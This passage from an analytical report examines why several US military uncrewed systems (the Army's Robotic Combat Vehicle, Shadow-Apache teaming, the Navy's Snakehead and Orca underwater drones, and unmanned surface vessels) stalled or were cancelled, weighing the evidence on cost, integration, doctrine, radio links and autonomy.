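Operators need a vehicle to follow the robot, and that vehicle needs its own driver. Because it comes within the enemy's range, it also needs armour and probably other troops to protect it. Operators in the vehicle can help only nearby robots and have to stay there even when those robots are parked, whereas a crew in a distant building could help whichever robot needed it and hand over to a fresh shift. Each extra robot under constant control also needs its own video stream, and Norman said the Army could not set aside a large part of its network for robots.

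Satellites in low orbit might help. One Army source told Breaking Defense that adding a Starlink terminal would not be "horribly hard". Major General Glenn Dean, who ran the Army's ground vehicle programmes, worried that satellite delays above about 250 milliseconds would make drivers overcorrect and might make shots miss. That objection is stronger against satellites in high orbit, almost 36,000 km up. Starlink satellites orbit at about 550 km, which cuts the signal's travel time to a few milliseconds, although processing the video and routing it through the network add more delay. An enemy could also jam the link.

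### Cancellation and cost

The Army planned to spend just over $900 million to develop the RCV from 2023 to 2029. In March 2025 Textron's Ripsaw 3 won the competition, but the Army never signed the contract. That May, Dean told staff in an email that the RCV would "stop development", according to Breaking Defense's *Army to cancel planned Robotic Combat Vehicle award, pause howitzer competition*. One Army source said the service did not want to depend on one company and pay "almost $3 million per copy". Army leaders had also picked out the programme while looking for 8 percent cuts to fund higher priorities.

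*The Road Ahead Is Unmanned* (Luber and Navas, 2025) gives similar reasons, saying the Army found the RCV expensive and too focused on hardware. Senator Susan Collins called the decision "a real mistake" (Defense Daily, *Collins Slams Army’s Decision To Cancel Robotic Combat Vehicle*). The Congressional Research Service saw the cancellation as a move to a cheaper approach, not the end of the idea. By August 2025 the Army had started a new effort based on commercial vehicles, with a limit of $650,000 each (IDGA, *From RCV to UGCRV the Army Resets Its Unmanned Ground Strategy*), so it could buy four for the price of one RCV.

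The stated reasons concern money and suppliers, not the radio. The radio link may still have contributed indirectly, because a $3 million price is harder to justify for a robot that needs two or three soldiers close behind it. This is an inference, and the Army might have cut an expensive vehicle even if its radio had worked perfectly.

### Would better autonomy have removed the need for the link?

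One view is that the RCV's short range was really a failure of AI, because robots that could drive themselves would not have needed continuous video for steering, and soldiers could have stayed further back. Dean accepted much of this in Breaking Defense's *Frustrations mount over Army’s Robotic Combat Vehicle autonomy, acquisition approach* (2024), saying that the early robots would not have much autonomy, so soldiers would have to stay close and steer nearly every move.

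The software was weak. The Army had worked on it for more than 12 years, but on Saudi highways in 2024 an earlier Army system with the same core software made trucks stop for speed bumps and bridges. Minadeo (2024) reports in *Army Robotic Combat Vehicle faces a challenge on two fronts* that Dean called the RCV's autonomy "not that great" that November and said soldiers often had to take over. Some companies and senators thought the Army should buy commercial software instead. But after a test of off-road software in June 2024, an official said industry was "nowhere near where people think". The official may have wanted to defend the Army's own product, though driving off-road is much harder than driving on roads.

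How autonomous the robots are also limits how many one soldier can look after, and a better radio would not change this limit. One soldier can look after 12 robots only if each needs help for at most five minutes an hour and no two need it at once.

The Army wanted a person to decide on every shot, so an armed robot would need a radio link even if it drove itself perfectly. If the link only had to carry a few still pictures and a yes or no, it would need far less data than continuous video and could reach further. But the robot would have to stop shooting whenever the enemy jammed the link, most likely in the middle of a fight. The Pentagon could relax the rule, since its directive requires reviews of autonomous weapons but doesn't ban them outright. The software would then have to recognise civilians and surrendering soldiers, which is much harder than avoiding a ditch.

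The objection is about half right for the RCV. Perfect driving software would have let it scout beyond radio range. A perfect link would have let its operators sit safely in the rear, although each robot would still have needed two of them. Either improvement might have made the vehicle worth buying, so the strong claim that better AI would not have changed the outcome is unproven. According to Aliotta, the Army concluded after the 2020 trial that it needed a dependable link, steadier sensors and weapons, and better autonomous movement.

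The objection is weaker for the Uran-9. Software that could drive it back into radio range might have shortened its long losses of contact, but would not have fixed its springs or gun.

In September 2025, O'Donnell (2025), the historian of the Army team that set the RCV's requirements, wrote in *Interwar Mechanization to Transformative Robotization* that the US Army still lacked a consensus on how to use ground robots, which units should have them and how to train their operators. Quinn had made much the same complaint 17 years earlier. By the time O'Donnell wrote, ground robots were already doing some of the fighting in Ukraine, as RUSI's *‘Robots don’t bleed’* describes.

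## Shadow drones and Apache helicopters: unit organisation and doctrine

The US Army never settled which units should own its ground robots, but in 2015 it assigned the RQ-7 Shadow, an unarmed reconnaissance drone with a wingspan of about 20 feet (6 m), to the same squadrons as the AH-64 Apache attack helicopter. Ten years later the Army no longer had the drone or the squadrons. Soldiers controlled the Shadow from a ground station, so weak AI explains little of this. The case is useful because the same aircraft was worth much more to some units than to others.

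In what the Army calls manned-unmanned teaming, crewed and uncrewed aircraft share video, targets or control during a mission. For example, a drone can find a target and point a laser at it while an Apache waits behind a hill. The Apache fires a missile that homes in on the reflected light, so its crew can stay out of the enemy's view.

### Task Force ODIN

The Army's model for teaming drones with helicopters came from Iraq. In 2006 the 25th Combat Aviation Brigade paired the drones of Task Force ODIN (Observe, Detect, Identify, Neutralize) with an Apache battalion to find roadside bombs and important enemy fighters, as Steckler recounts in *Army Aviation's Wasted Decade* (2026). The task force flew armed and unarmed drones and kept modifying them. When ground relay towers couldn't reach far enough, soldiers fitted drones to pass on radio messages.

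Colonel A.T. Ball, who commanded the brigade, told Steckler that missions succeeded 80 percent of the time when the aircraft worked alone and up to 95 percent when they worked as a team. Success meant killing the enemy with no American casualties. If the figures are right, teaming cut the failure rate by up to three quarters.

But they are too weak to rely on. Ball was recalling his own brigade's record almost two decades later, and Steckler gives neither the number of missions nor an independent source. "Up to" suggests that 95 percent was the best result rather than the average. If it came from 20 missions, 19 of which succeeded, the true rate could easily have been as low as 80 percent. The missions may also have differed, because a team probably set out more often when a drone had already found somebody to attack. That would raise its success rate even if the drone added nothing afterwards.

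It is reasonable to believe that the teams did better, but not to trust any particular figure for how much better. Jamie LaValley, then a captain in the Apache battalion, also thought he had seen the future of warfare. But we can learn little about the Shadow from either man's account, because ODIN used an earlier version of it, and only in a limited role alongside armed drones.

### One squadron for both aircraft

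The Army's 2014 restructuring plan retired the OH-58D Kiowa Warrior, a small armed scout helicopter, and gave its work to Apaches and Shadows. Colonel Jeff White, who oversaw requirements for reconnaissance and attack helicopters, called teaming the two aircraft part of a "bridging strategy" for the loss of the Kiowas, according to Breaking Defense. The Shadow was available, familiar and cheaper than the larger Gray Eagle, which could carry missiles. Textron, the Shadow's maker, had shown that the drone could also carry a light missile, but the Army had no plans to arm it.

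The first squadron formed at Fort Bliss, Texas, in March 2015. It had just under 500 soldiers, 24 Apaches and 12 Shadows, and nine more Apache units were to follow, according to Army Times' *Army’s first Apache, Shadow unit prepares to deploy* (2015).

There was a good argument for putting both aircraft under one commander. In *First unit fields Apache-Shadow combo* (Vergun, 2015), the squadron's commander, Lieutenant Colonel RJ Garcia, said that Apache crews had already worked with Shadows from nearby ground brigades, but the two commanders' orders sometimes prevented them from working together. In the new squadron, drone operators went to the pilots' weekly briefings and learned how the pilots wanted them to use the drone's sensors.

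The Army distinguishes five levels of control that a helicopter crew can have over a drone:

| Level | What the helicopter crew can do |
|---|---|
| 1 | Receive the drone's video or data indirectly |
| 2 | Receive it directly from the drone |
| 3 | Control the drone's sensors or weapons |
| 4 | Direct its flight |
| 5 | Control everything, including launch and recovery |

The newest Apaches could operate at up to level 4. In a live-fire test at Dugway Proving Ground in Utah, an Apache pilot took level 3 control of a Shadow and used its laser to mark a target (U.S. Army's *Aerial MUM-T reaches new heights at DPG*). But an officer whose Apaches had teamed with Gray Eagles told Vergun that pilots usually left the flying to the operators on the ground.

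### From infantry to aviation

Before the change, Shadows had flown hundreds of thousands of hours, mostly gathering intelligence for brigade combat teams, the Army's main ground formations. Jim Lollar, a former Shadow operator who saw the move to aviation, told Steckler that infantry units considered the drone a "valued asset", while aviation units saw it as "just a liability".

The Shadow's faults mattered much more to an Apache squadron than to a ground brigade, because the two needed different things from it. A brigade mainly wanted to watch a road or a village for hours. It could plan flights from an established base, and start earlier if the Shadow took a long time to launch. A squadron wanted a scout that could leave at short notice, fly in the same weather as the helicopters and follow them to rough landing sites.

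Other evidence partly supports Lollar. Ground brigades had kept some of their Shadows, and in May 2024 a brigade equipped with Stryker armoured vehicles trained without them for the first time. It reported that their absence "substantially restricted" its ability to answer its commander's main intelligence questions, according to Aviation Digest (2024), the Army aviation branch's professional bulletin. But the brigade had lost its smaller Raven drones too. Another observation from the exercise was that ground brigades struggled to fit such drones into their plans and typically planned for them no more than 24 hours ahead. Ground units evidently missed the Shadow, but they may not have used it well.

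The squadrons' purpose was also unclear. Officially, they existed for reconnaissance and security, which meant finding the enemy and protecting other troops from surprise. But Major Ryan Kirkeby, a former operations officer and executive officer of one squadron, wrote in Aviation Digest that ground commanders asked it to carry out the same attacks as any other Apache battalion. The Shadow would therefore do most of the scouting, and the Apaches would join when they were needed to fire.

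In Steckler's view, the Army treated drones as accessories to helicopters instead of working out new ways to fight with them. One piece of evidence is that Captain Jeremy Paquin, a troop commander in the first squadron, talked about moving Shadow operators from an intelligence mindset to "a gun pilot mentality". His remark can also be read more favourably to the Army, because he called the Shadow the hunter and the Apache the killer, which gave drone crews a larger part in the fight than before. Clearer evidence comes from 2016, when Major General Michael Lundy, then head of the Army's aviation centre, argued against buying more drones because at some point "you start taking away from manned platforms".

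Differences in rank made it harder for Apache pilots and Shadow operators to cooperate. Apache pilots were officers and warrant officers (technical specialists who rank between enlisted soldiers and commissioned officers) who had been through flight school. Shadow operators were enlisted soldiers with less training, lower pay and more menial chores. Their platoon leaders were warrant officers who didn't need to have operated a drone. The two groups also trained far apart, in Arizona and Alabama.

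### Launch, weather and the cockpit

Apache crews could be ready to take off at a moment's notice, but the Shadow had a long launch sequence. It launched from a catapult but needed a solid runway to land, and the Army had to build one where none existed. The squadrons were training to operate from rough sites without being noticed, but the runway tied the drone to a fixed place, and it was so loud that soldiers compared it to a flying lawnmower.

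According to Steckler, the Shadow couldn't fly in winds that Apaches routinely handled. The Army acknowledged that rain was also a problem. Lieutenant Colonel Tory Burgess, its product manager for the Shadow, wanted the drone to withstand two inches (5 cm) of rain an hour so that it could go where the Apaches went, Government Executive reported in *Drone-Helicopter Teams Performing ‘Very Well’ Against ISIS* (2016). Burgess said only two of the four Shadows in a platoon had a laser for marking targets. A squadron with three platoons therefore had six laser-equipped drones for 24 Apaches, before allowing for breakdowns.

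Basic mistakes such as a badly placed antenna made the cockpit's connection to the drone unreliable. An Apache's two crew members must fly, navigate, talk on several radios and search for targets with the helicopter's own sensors. If the link to the drone failed, one of them had to stop using those sensors and fix the link, so it was easier to ignore the drone. Even before the first squadron deployed, Paquin told Army Times that the new cockpit software was "not intuitive" and took practice.

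Many crews didn't get enough practice. Kirkeby supported the pairing, but nine years after the first squadron formed, he asked readers of Aviation Digest questions as basic as when their troops had last used data from a Shadow on a routine training flight and whether their drone operators could work the radio relay.

The Army also discouraged units from experimenting. According to Steckler, units investigated Shadow crashes in nearly the same way as helicopter crashes, although a drone costs much less and has nobody aboard. Commanders therefore had good reason not to test the drone in difficult conditions.

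### Deploying without the drones

The first squadron took its Shadows to the Middle East in the summer of 2015. When it came home the next year, Burgess told Government Executive that, according to early reports, the drones had "performed very well". Shephard's *Shadows and Apaches team for Iraq ops* also quotes Army officials as saying that the teams had made a "significant impact". These comments came from officials with an interest in the programme and contain no figures, and Burgess spoke when the Army had only started to review the deployment. Even so, the comments make it hard to argue that the pairing was useless from the beginning.

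Some later squadrons left their Shadows at home. One company commander told Steckler this was because "we had more reliable and lethal ISR ...". Bringing the Shadows would have meant finding room for their crews, mechanics, spare parts and runway. Even a working Shadow might not have been worth the trouble when better drones were already flying there. Steckler doesn't say how many squadrons made this choice.

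### Why the programme lasted a decade

Steckler attributes the Army's failure to stop sooner, when units were leaving the drones behind, to a culture that promotes officers who persist and report success. Junior leaders had no clear way to give candid feedback, and when more senior officers questioned the project, their superiors blamed the poor results on weak leadership or lack of effort.

Steckler's squadron is the main example. In 2021 the Army named it the best aviation battalion, largely for its work on teaming. It was the first to qualify Apache and Shadow crews together at the highest level of aerial gunnery, but only in training the unit had arranged around the drone's limits. Steckler's account is believable partly because it reflects badly on an award the squadron won. LaValley, who later commanded a squadron with the same task, also thought the Army had gone backwards since Iraq.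 Still, most of the critical testimony reaches the public through Steckler, who uses it to argue for changes in how the Army trains and promotes people.

Steckler makes a weaker point in citing Kirkeby's article as a sign of the Army's stubbornness. The Army published the article, which praises the pairing, in 2024, months after announcing the Shadow's retirement. But Kirkeby wrote that the decision had come while the article was being prepared, and called the timing "slightly awkward". Aviation Digest also states that its articles are their writers' opinions, not Army policy.

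The military may have kept the Shadow for the simpler reason that, once the Kiowas were retired, the squadrons had no other scout of their own. In 2016 it expected to keep the drone until 2030, according to Government Executive. Stopping early would have meant paying for a replacement or admitting that the Kiowas had been retired too soon. No official has given this as the reason, but it would have kept the programme going even if every unit had reported honestly.

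### Was the Shadow simply obsolete?

The Army said it retired the Shadow because the drone was "not capable" on today's battlefield, according to AviationPros' *Fort Carson Apache Pilots Collaborate with Gray Eagle Drones* (2024). The training unit held a farewell ceremony on 19 March 2024 (U.S. Army's *Shadow UAS retires after decades of service*), and Army headquarters ordered Shadow flights to stop by 1 April. The requirements for a replacement, which included vertical take-off and landing, control on the move, simpler logistics and less noise, largely addressed the Shadow's faults.

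The Shadow was the wrong drone to work with Apaches from the start, because it was already noisy, slow to launch and dependent on a runway when the Army chose it for that job. Calling it "obsolete" is misleading, since the word implies that it once suited the job. It was also old, having entered service around 1999, and the war in Ukraine later gave the Army further reasons to retire it.

Kirkeby's account of a desert exercise in late 2023 is the best defence of the pairing. One squadron kept its Shadows in the air almost constantly and launched its Apaches only when the drones had found enough targets. In one battle the drones led to the destruction of important air defences and two batteries of self-propelled guns, with no damage to the squadron's aircraft. However, the enemy was simulated, and Kirkeby had served in the squadron. The drones mostly scouted ahead, often for artillery, much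 as they had for ground brigades. Kirkeby presents close teaming, in which a Shadow marks a target for an Apache's missile, as an alternative for other circumstances. The exercise shows that an aviation unit could use the Shadow well, but it is weaker evidence for the kind of teaming the Army had wanted.

Apache crews' work with Gray Eagles is the closest thing to a test of a better drone. Pilots from Fort Carson, Colorado, worked with Gray Eagles in the Middle East in 2023, and one pilot told AviationPros that the drones supplied information 20 to 30 minutes before the helicopters arrived. The Gray Eagles belonged to the wider aviation brigade instead of the Apache squadron, so drones and helicopters didn't have to share a squadron to work together. Sharing one could still help, because Apaches far outnumbered Gray Eagles and a squadron had no guarantee of getting one.

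Better autonomy alone would probably not have saved the Shadow. Good software could have made up for the operators' shorter training and reduced the work in the Apache's cockpit, but it could not have made the drone quieter, moved the antenna or removed the need for a runway. Apache crews do seem to have found a more suitable drone with similar autonomy useful, though the evidence is one pilot's account. The strong claim that better AI would not have changed the outcome therefore has more support here than for the robot mule or the Robotic Combat Vehicle. Integration was the main constraint. The effect of doctrine is harder to judge, because the Army never gave these squadrons a drone that suited them.

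The Army disbanded the squadrons in a wider restructuring that cut half of the Apache formations in each division's aviation brigade, according to Irregular Warfare Initiative's *Angle of Attack*. Their end therefore doesn't show whether teaming drones with Apaches worked. The Army has since put drones back into an Apache battalion, with a new troop at Fort Riley, Kansas (Army Recognition's *U.S. Army deploys Apache helicopter drone wingmen in new launched effects unit*). The new drones are meant to find targets before the helicopters come within range of enemy weapons, so their main job is still to scout for Apaches.

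## The Snakehead underwater drone: no submarine to carry it

The Army could build the runway that its Shadow drone needed, but the US Navy had very few submarines to spare that could carry, release and recover Snakehead, a large underwater drone. The Navy christened the first Snakehead in February 2022 and by April was asking Congress to end the programme. A bigger drone, Orca, needed no submarine, but it ran years late and the Navy has since moved away from it too.

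### Why a submarine had to carry it

Snakehead was the largest drone the Navy planned to launch from submarines. It would stay out longer, dive deeper and carry more than the small and medium ones, according to *Navy team christens first Snakehead advanced undersea vehicle prototype* (2022), a statement from NAVSEA, the command that buys the Navy's ships. Snakehead's main jobs were to gather intelligence and help hunt enemy submarines.

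Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, made the fullest case for Snakehead in *The Navy Needs Large, Unmanned Subs like Snakehead to Defeat Undersea Defenses*. China and Russia are laying listening devices on the seabed and could add mines and active sonar, so American submarines need something to find these defences before a war. Medium drones soon run out of energy, and a ship that launches them has to wait nearby, which reveals the survey. The Navy intended Snakehead to run for several days.

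An underwater drone can't go very far, even in several days. One travelling at three knots (5.6 km/h) for four days could go about 140 nautical miles (260 km) out and the same distance back, with no time left for a survey. A submarine could carry it most of the way without anyone noticing.

### Getting out and back in

A small drone can leave a submarine through a torpedo tube, which is 21 inches (53 cm) across. Snakehead was about four feet (1.2 m) across. That gave it roughly five times as much room for batteries and equipment as a tube-sized drone of the same length, but it also needed a bigger opening.

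One option was to carry the drone in a missile tube. *Navy, Electric Boat Test Tube-Launched Underwater Vehicle* (Osborn, 2014) describes a lift that the submarine builder Electric Boat was testing that year. The lift raises the drone out of the upright tube, turns it and releases it. The returning drone docks with a buoy at the top of the tube and rides the lift back down. Electric Boat was adapting the lift for the Virginia Payload Module, an extra hull section with four wide missile tubes on newer Virginia-class attack submarines.

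The other option was a dry deck shelter, a steel hangar on a submarine's back from which Navy SEALs launch a small submersible. *Dry Deck Shelters* (Southard, 1999) describes how operators flood the hangar until its pressure matches the sea outside, open the outer door and roll out a track. The submersible then slides out on a cradle. When it returns, divers fasten it to the cradle and winch it in. A submarine needs a modified hatch and extra wiring, valves and pipes before it can carry a shelter.

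| Way out | Size limit | How the drone returns | What it displaces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Torpedo tube | 21 inches across | Swims into the tube | A torpedo |
| Wide missile tube with lift | 60 inches across, 23 ft long, 30,000 lb | Docks with a buoy, and the lift lowers it | About seven cruise missiles |
| Dry deck shelter | Must fit in the hangar of a shelter 9 ft wide and 38 ft long | Divers secure it and winch it in | The SEALs' submersible |

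The submarine also complicates the choice of battery. Lithium-ion cells store a lot of energy for their weight, but a faulty cell can overheat, set off neighbouring cells and release toxic gas, and a submerged crew can't get away from a fire. *Safety Testing of Lithium-Ion Batteries for Military Applications* (Simmons, 2023) outlines the Navy's tests, which include short-circuiting the battery, overcharging it and making one cell fail to see whether the failure spreads. The pass criteria depend on the host platform, so a battery that is acceptable on a surface ship may not be acceptable on a submarine. Senior officials can still approve a battery that fails a test if they accept the remaining risk.

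The Navy had reason to be careful. In November 2008, a fire badly damaged its only Advanced SEAL Delivery System, a 65-foot mini-submarine carried by larger submarines, while its batteries were recharging in port. Repairs would have cost $237 million, so Special Operations Command shelved the vessel, according to *Prototype mini-sub shelved* (Cole, 2009). Investigators had not yet determined the cause when the article was published.

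Batteries do not seem to have stopped Snakehead, though. Seapower described its lithium-ion batteries as certified in 2022. L3Harris' *A Major Milestone in Unmanned Systems Technology* (2024) announced the first production drones with lithium-ion batteries certified for American submarines, but this is the manufacturer's own claim. Those drones are small enough to fit in a torpedo tube.

### How Snakehead lost its way aboard

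The Navy had planned to launch Snakehead mainly from the Virginia Payload Module. Captain Scot Searles, the programme manager, said in April 2023 that when that plan fell through, "our way to get on and off submarines went away" (Breaking Defense (2023)).

The module still existed, but the Navy wanted Snakehead to suit its next class of attack submarine, SSN(X), which won't necessarily have the module. Carrying a Snakehead in one of the module's tubes would also have meant giving up about seven missiles. The module raises a submarine's load from 12 vertically launched missiles to 40, or seven more for each tube. Searles didn't mention this trade-off, but it probably counted against Snakehead.

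That left the dry deck shelters, which SEALs also wanted. The Navy and Special Operations Command were modernising three of them, due in 2022, 2023 and 2026, according to Seapower. Military Times' *Submarine delays push SEALs to find new underwater approaches* (2024) reported that only five were in service, each needing ten sailors to operate. The older Ohio-class submarines that carry them are retiring, and the Virginia-class boats that should take over are late. Clark added that a submarine carrying Snakehead in a shelter could do little else.

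In its 2023 budget book, published on 14 April 2022, the Navy blamed "misalignment of Snakehead LDUUV design and procurement efforts with submarine hosting interfaces" (an LDUUV is a large displacement unmanned undersea vehicle). In other words, the Navy had designed a drone that few of its submarines could carry. Fabey reports in *Pentagon budget 2023* that the Navy also cited cost and delays, both in developing the drone and in fitting it to Virginia-class submarines.

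The Navy expected to save about $186 million in 2023 and $517 million over five years by dropping the second phase and all later purchases. It had put about $236 million into the programme's main budget line from 2018 to 2022, based on yearly figures in HigherGov's *Large Unmanned Undersea Vehicles*. That money produced one vehicle, which completed 30 percent of its planned first-phase water tests in fiscal 2022, according to Inside Defense.

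### Other ships, other submarines

Clark thought the Navy had given up too soon. Amphibious ships, which carry landing craft, have a stern dock that they can flood, and a drone could swim out of a cradle there. Marines could also launch it from shore. Either way, engineers could have tested Snakehead without waiting for a submarine.

The Navy tried something close to this in October 2022. In Narragansett Bay, Rhode Island, it demonstrated launching Snakehead from land and a method meant for amphibious ships, with a recovery vehicle called Pharos (US Navy's *U.S. Navy Demonstrates New Launch and Recovery Solutions* (2022)). A sheltered bay is much easier than a ship in the open Pacific, but the demonstration weakens the argument that only a submarine could have launched Snakehead. The drawback is that an amphibious ship is easy to see, and if it stays well away from the enemy coast, the drone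 uses up its battery getting there.

Changing the submarine would be slower and more expensive. *VIRGINIA Block M* (Mills, Colgary and colleagues, 2024), a paper by four naval officers, sketches a Virginia-class boat with four large drones under a casing on its back. The changes would add 25 feet (7.6 m) of hull, reduce the boat's speed by about a knot and cost $320 million for the first one. The officers worried about how water would flow over the casing and recommended starting with a smaller launcher attached to the top of a submarine. They also wanted the Navy to work out its drone tactics in time to influence the next submarine's design, though Snakehead's planners had needed those decisions years earlier.

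Congress split over the cancellation. In July 2022 the Senate Armed Services Committee recommended another $100 million for Snakehead, despite its "schedule underperformance". The appropriators, who decide what the military can spend, let the programme end that December. Defense Daily reported that they "encouraged" the Navy to try commercial drones. House appropriators later proposed $35 million for testing commercial models that "do not require submarines as host platforms" (Inside Defense's *House lawmakers support testing commercial LDUUVs*).

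NAVSEA then asked industry what it could offer, according to Defense Daily's *Navy Begins Outreach To Industry For Commercial Large Diameter UUV*. The Navy also requested about $7 million to keep testing its one Snakehead in 2024 and forecast less than $3 million a year by 2027, which is enough to run a test vehicle but not to buy a fleet.

### Was the software good enough?

By August 2022 the prototype had made 155 trips and run for just over 78 hours, Defense Daily reported. The trips averaged half an hour, but the Navy wanted the drone to work alone for days. As of April 2023 the Navy had also not tested it at greater depths. Trips and hours are also weak evidence about the autonomy software, because they don't show how often a person had to step in, how far the drone drifted off course without satellite navigation, or how it responded to unexpected obstacles.

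In the closest thing to a criticism of the software, appropriators urged the Navy to take advantage of commercial advances in "autonomy, endurance, and multi-mission payload capability" (Breaking Defense's *After a year in limbo* (2023)). They evidently thought companies had caught up with Snakehead or overtaken it, but their text does not compare Snakehead with commercial systems.

Better software would almost certainly not have saved the programme. It could have made docking more reliable and perhaps spared the divers some work, but it could not have freed a shelter, put a payload module on SSN(X), or made the battery last long enough for Snakehead to cross an ocean alone. So the first half of the strong claim is better supported here than it was for the robot mule.

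If the Navy had had a suitable submarine to carry Snakehead, it would probably have paid for the second phase. It might still have rejected the drone after that, because the drone was late and expensive and most of its tests were still to come.

A smaller drone's record offers some support for the view that Snakehead's problem was its fit with submarines. In 2025 the attack submarine USS Delaware launched and recovered a Yellow Moray through a torpedo tube on three trips of about six to ten hours each. The drone followed a pre-programmed route, so its autonomy was modest, but the submarine could carry it without a shelter or divers. The first attempts, in a Norwegian fjord that February, had failed because the drone couldn't get back into the tube. After a support vessel picked it up, technicians found a damaged part, and the Navy shipped it to the United States for repair and back (Cole,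 2025, *USS Delaware Completes First Yellow Moray UUV Operations*). This is the Navy's own account of one submarine's deployment, and it doesn't show that such drones have become routine.

### Orca

Boeing's Orca is nearly a submarine itself, so it can leave from a pier and doesn't need another submarine to carry it. It is about 85 feet (26 m) long, displaces about 85 tons and has a diesel-electric drive with a range of 6,000 nautical miles (Naval News' *First Look at the US Navy’s Orca XLUUV with Massive Payload Module*). Its first job was to lay mines in secret from a 34-foot payload section. Much of its bulk comes from the engine and fuel it needs for a journey that Snakehead would have made aboard a submarine.

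In May 2022 Searles, who also managed Orca, told a conference that Orca would reach the fleet in less than five years and that no other first-of-class ship had gone from concept to fielding so fast (Burgess (2022), in *Navy's Orca XLUUV Will Carry 34-Foot Payload Module for Mine Laying*).

Congress's auditors at the Government Accountability Office (GAO) disagreed. GAO's *Extra Large Unmanned Undersea Vehicle* found the five-vehicle effort at least $242 million, or 64 percent, over its original estimate and at least three years late. Those figures imply an original estimate of about $378 million and a total of about $620 million, or $124 million a vehicle. Boeing had planned to deliver the first vehicle in December 2020 and all five by the end of 2022. At the time of the audit, the Navy and Boeing expected all five to be delivered between February and June 2024.

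Boeing already had a prototype, Echo Voyager, but the Navy's version, Orca, differed so much that the company had to redesign critical parts. Boeing didn't grasp the full effect of those changes until it had started building. The Navy would normally have checked first that the contractor was ready, but it didn't require a review because Orca counted as a research prototype. The pandemic then made the delays worse.

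These were failures of engineering and management, and none of the five operational constraints describes them well. GAO's summary of its findings doesn't rate how well Orca navigates or makes decisions, so the delays aren't evidence for or against its AI software. Orca was late even though it doesn't need a host platform.

A Pentagon plan for spending money from a 2025 budget law confirms that the Navy is moving away from Orca, according to Defense Daily's *Spending Plan Outlines How Navy Seeks To Expand UUV Production*. In April 2025 the Pentagon asked companies for a new class of extra-large underwater drone, under a project called CAMP. It wanted a vehicle that could leave payloads on the seabed, as Orca was meant to do, but could also be shipped as ordinary commercial freight.

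In March 2026 the Navy and the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit chose Anduril's Dive-XL for CAMP, with a long demonstration due within four months of the contract (Fletcher, 2026, *US Navy partners with Anduril to develop XL underwater vessel*). The Defense Innovation Unit also selected Kongsberg of Norway and Oceaneering of the United States, which are working on a joint design. They have two other competitors, according to Baird Maritime's *Partnership selected for US War Department's large UUV development program*.

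The Dive-XL fits in freight containers, so a truck or train can take it to a port. It runs entirely on electricity and can travel more than 2,000 nautical miles, about a third of Orca's range. Guam is about 1,500 nautical miles from Taiwan, so a Dive-XL launched from Guam could probably reach Taiwan but not get back. To return, it would need a port closer to the fighting or a ship to pick it up.

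## Ships without crews: engines that nobody can repair at sea

Uncrewed surface ships don't need a submarine to carry them, and they can burn diesel for the whole voyage instead of relying on a battery. But diesel engines need regular maintenance, and nobody is aboard to do it. In the 2021 defence act, Congress required the US Navy to run engines for a month without anyone touching them before it began formal development of its largest uncrewed ships. Six engine systems had passed by the end of 2024. The Navy then dropped its plans for a separate large ship anyway, and in September 2026 it ordered 30 medium ones.

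### What a crew does besides steering

Sailors change clogged fuel and oil filters, tighten leaking pipes, drain water from the fuel, clean salt off sensors and reset tripped circuit breakers. Most of these jobs take minutes, but neglecting one of them can stop the ship.

A ship's diesel engine usually sheds its heat into seawater pumped in through the hull. If weed or plastic blocks the intake, the engine heats up until a safety device shuts it off. On a crewed ship, a sailor hears the alarm, switches the flow to a second strainer and cleans the first. An uncrewed ship needs enough clean strainers for the whole voyage, plus a sensor to detect the falling flow, a motor to turn the valve and software to control it, all of which can also fail.

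Suppose a ship's machinery develops a small fault every 100 hours on average, and a sailor fixes each one in an hour. The ship then works 99 percent of the time. Without a crew, the same machinery has less than one chance in a thousand of running for 30 days without a fault. Designers of crewless ships therefore have to prevent the faults or build in spares that take over automatically.

The Navy's early test ships did not settle whether this was possible. Sea Hunter, a 132-foot (40 m) prototype that DARPA launched in 2016, could cross an ocean with little human help. In January 2019 its builder, Leidos, announced that it had sailed from San Diego to Hawaii and back with no crew. However, people from an escort vessel briefly boarded it to check the electrical and propulsion systems. This is a company's account of one voyage, but it suggests that the navigation software was closer to working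 without a crew than the machinery was.

Later test ships, including Ranger and Mariner, could carry a crew when needed. That made experiments easier, but Defense-Aerospace's *Congress Wants Navy Drone Ships Built With No Crew Option* (2025) argues that a crew option can hide reliability problems for a while. Its examples of what goes wrong with nobody aboard include fouled sensors, troublesome fuel systems and software that needs attention. Space for people also costs money. TWZ's *Crew Optional Designs Could Be Barred By Law From Navy’s Drone Ship* points out that a ship without a crew needs no bunks, galley or toilets.

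### The 720-hour rule

The Large Unmanned Surface Vessel (LUSV) worried Congress. The Navy wanted it to carry extra missiles for the fleet. It would be more than 200 feet (61 m) long and displace about 1,500 tons. In 2020 the Navy paid six industry teams to sketch designs.

In July 2020, the U.S. House of Representatives' *H.R. 6395* (2020) would have barred the Navy from buying any large vessels in fiscal 2021 until Congress received a certification that the technology was mature. The final act set a more specific condition, that an engine system run for 720 continuous hours, or 30 days, before the LUSV could enter formal development, according to the U.S. Navy (2023). The act also required the Navy to send Congress a report and certification at least 30 days before using research money to buy a large or medium vessel (AGORA, *FY2021 NDAA, Division A, Title II, Section 227*).

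Representative Rob Wittman said at a March 2021 hearing that the large unmanned vessel "doesn't possess the engineering plant to provide the desired autonomy" (House Armed Services Committee, *Unmanned Systems of the Department of the Navy*, 2022). He also recalled that the Navy had spent $700 million over 16 years on a remote minehunting system before ending it.

Vice Admiral James Kilby, who oversaw the Navy's warfare requirements, told the same hearing that the ship's mechanical and electrical reliability certainly needed tests on land. For the weapons, he expected the problem to be the autonomy needed to prepare and fire the missile launcher, because the launcher itself was already dependable.

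### The tests on land

In December 2023, in Chesapeake, Virginia, a 1,550-kilowatt Caterpillar diesel generator became the first engine system to pass the test. The testers ran it for a preliminary 100 hours, then for 720 hours with no repairs or routine maintenance.

To pass, an engine had to run without developing any problem that would have needed maintenance during a 30-day voyage, according to the U.S. Navy (2024), which announced in March 2024 that four systems had passed. The sixth finished that September, and Wilson (2024), in *Navy completes congressionally mandated USV engine testing on six systems*, reported that all six could now go into large uncrewed ships. Some were main engines and others were generators.

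The Navy concluded that propulsion systems were mature enough to power an uncrewed ship for 30 days without maintenance. The tests only partly support that conclusion, because an engine on a workshop floor doesn't roll, draw in salty air or seaweed, or undergo a jump in load each time a wave lifts the propeller.

The last test also took surprisingly long. It ran for 78 days, from 19 June to 5 September (U.S. Navy, 2024), although the preliminary run and the test itself should take just over 34. The Navy did not explain the difference. Setting up the equipment could account for it, but so could a failed first attempt, which would make the eventual pass less impressive.

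### How much one good month proves

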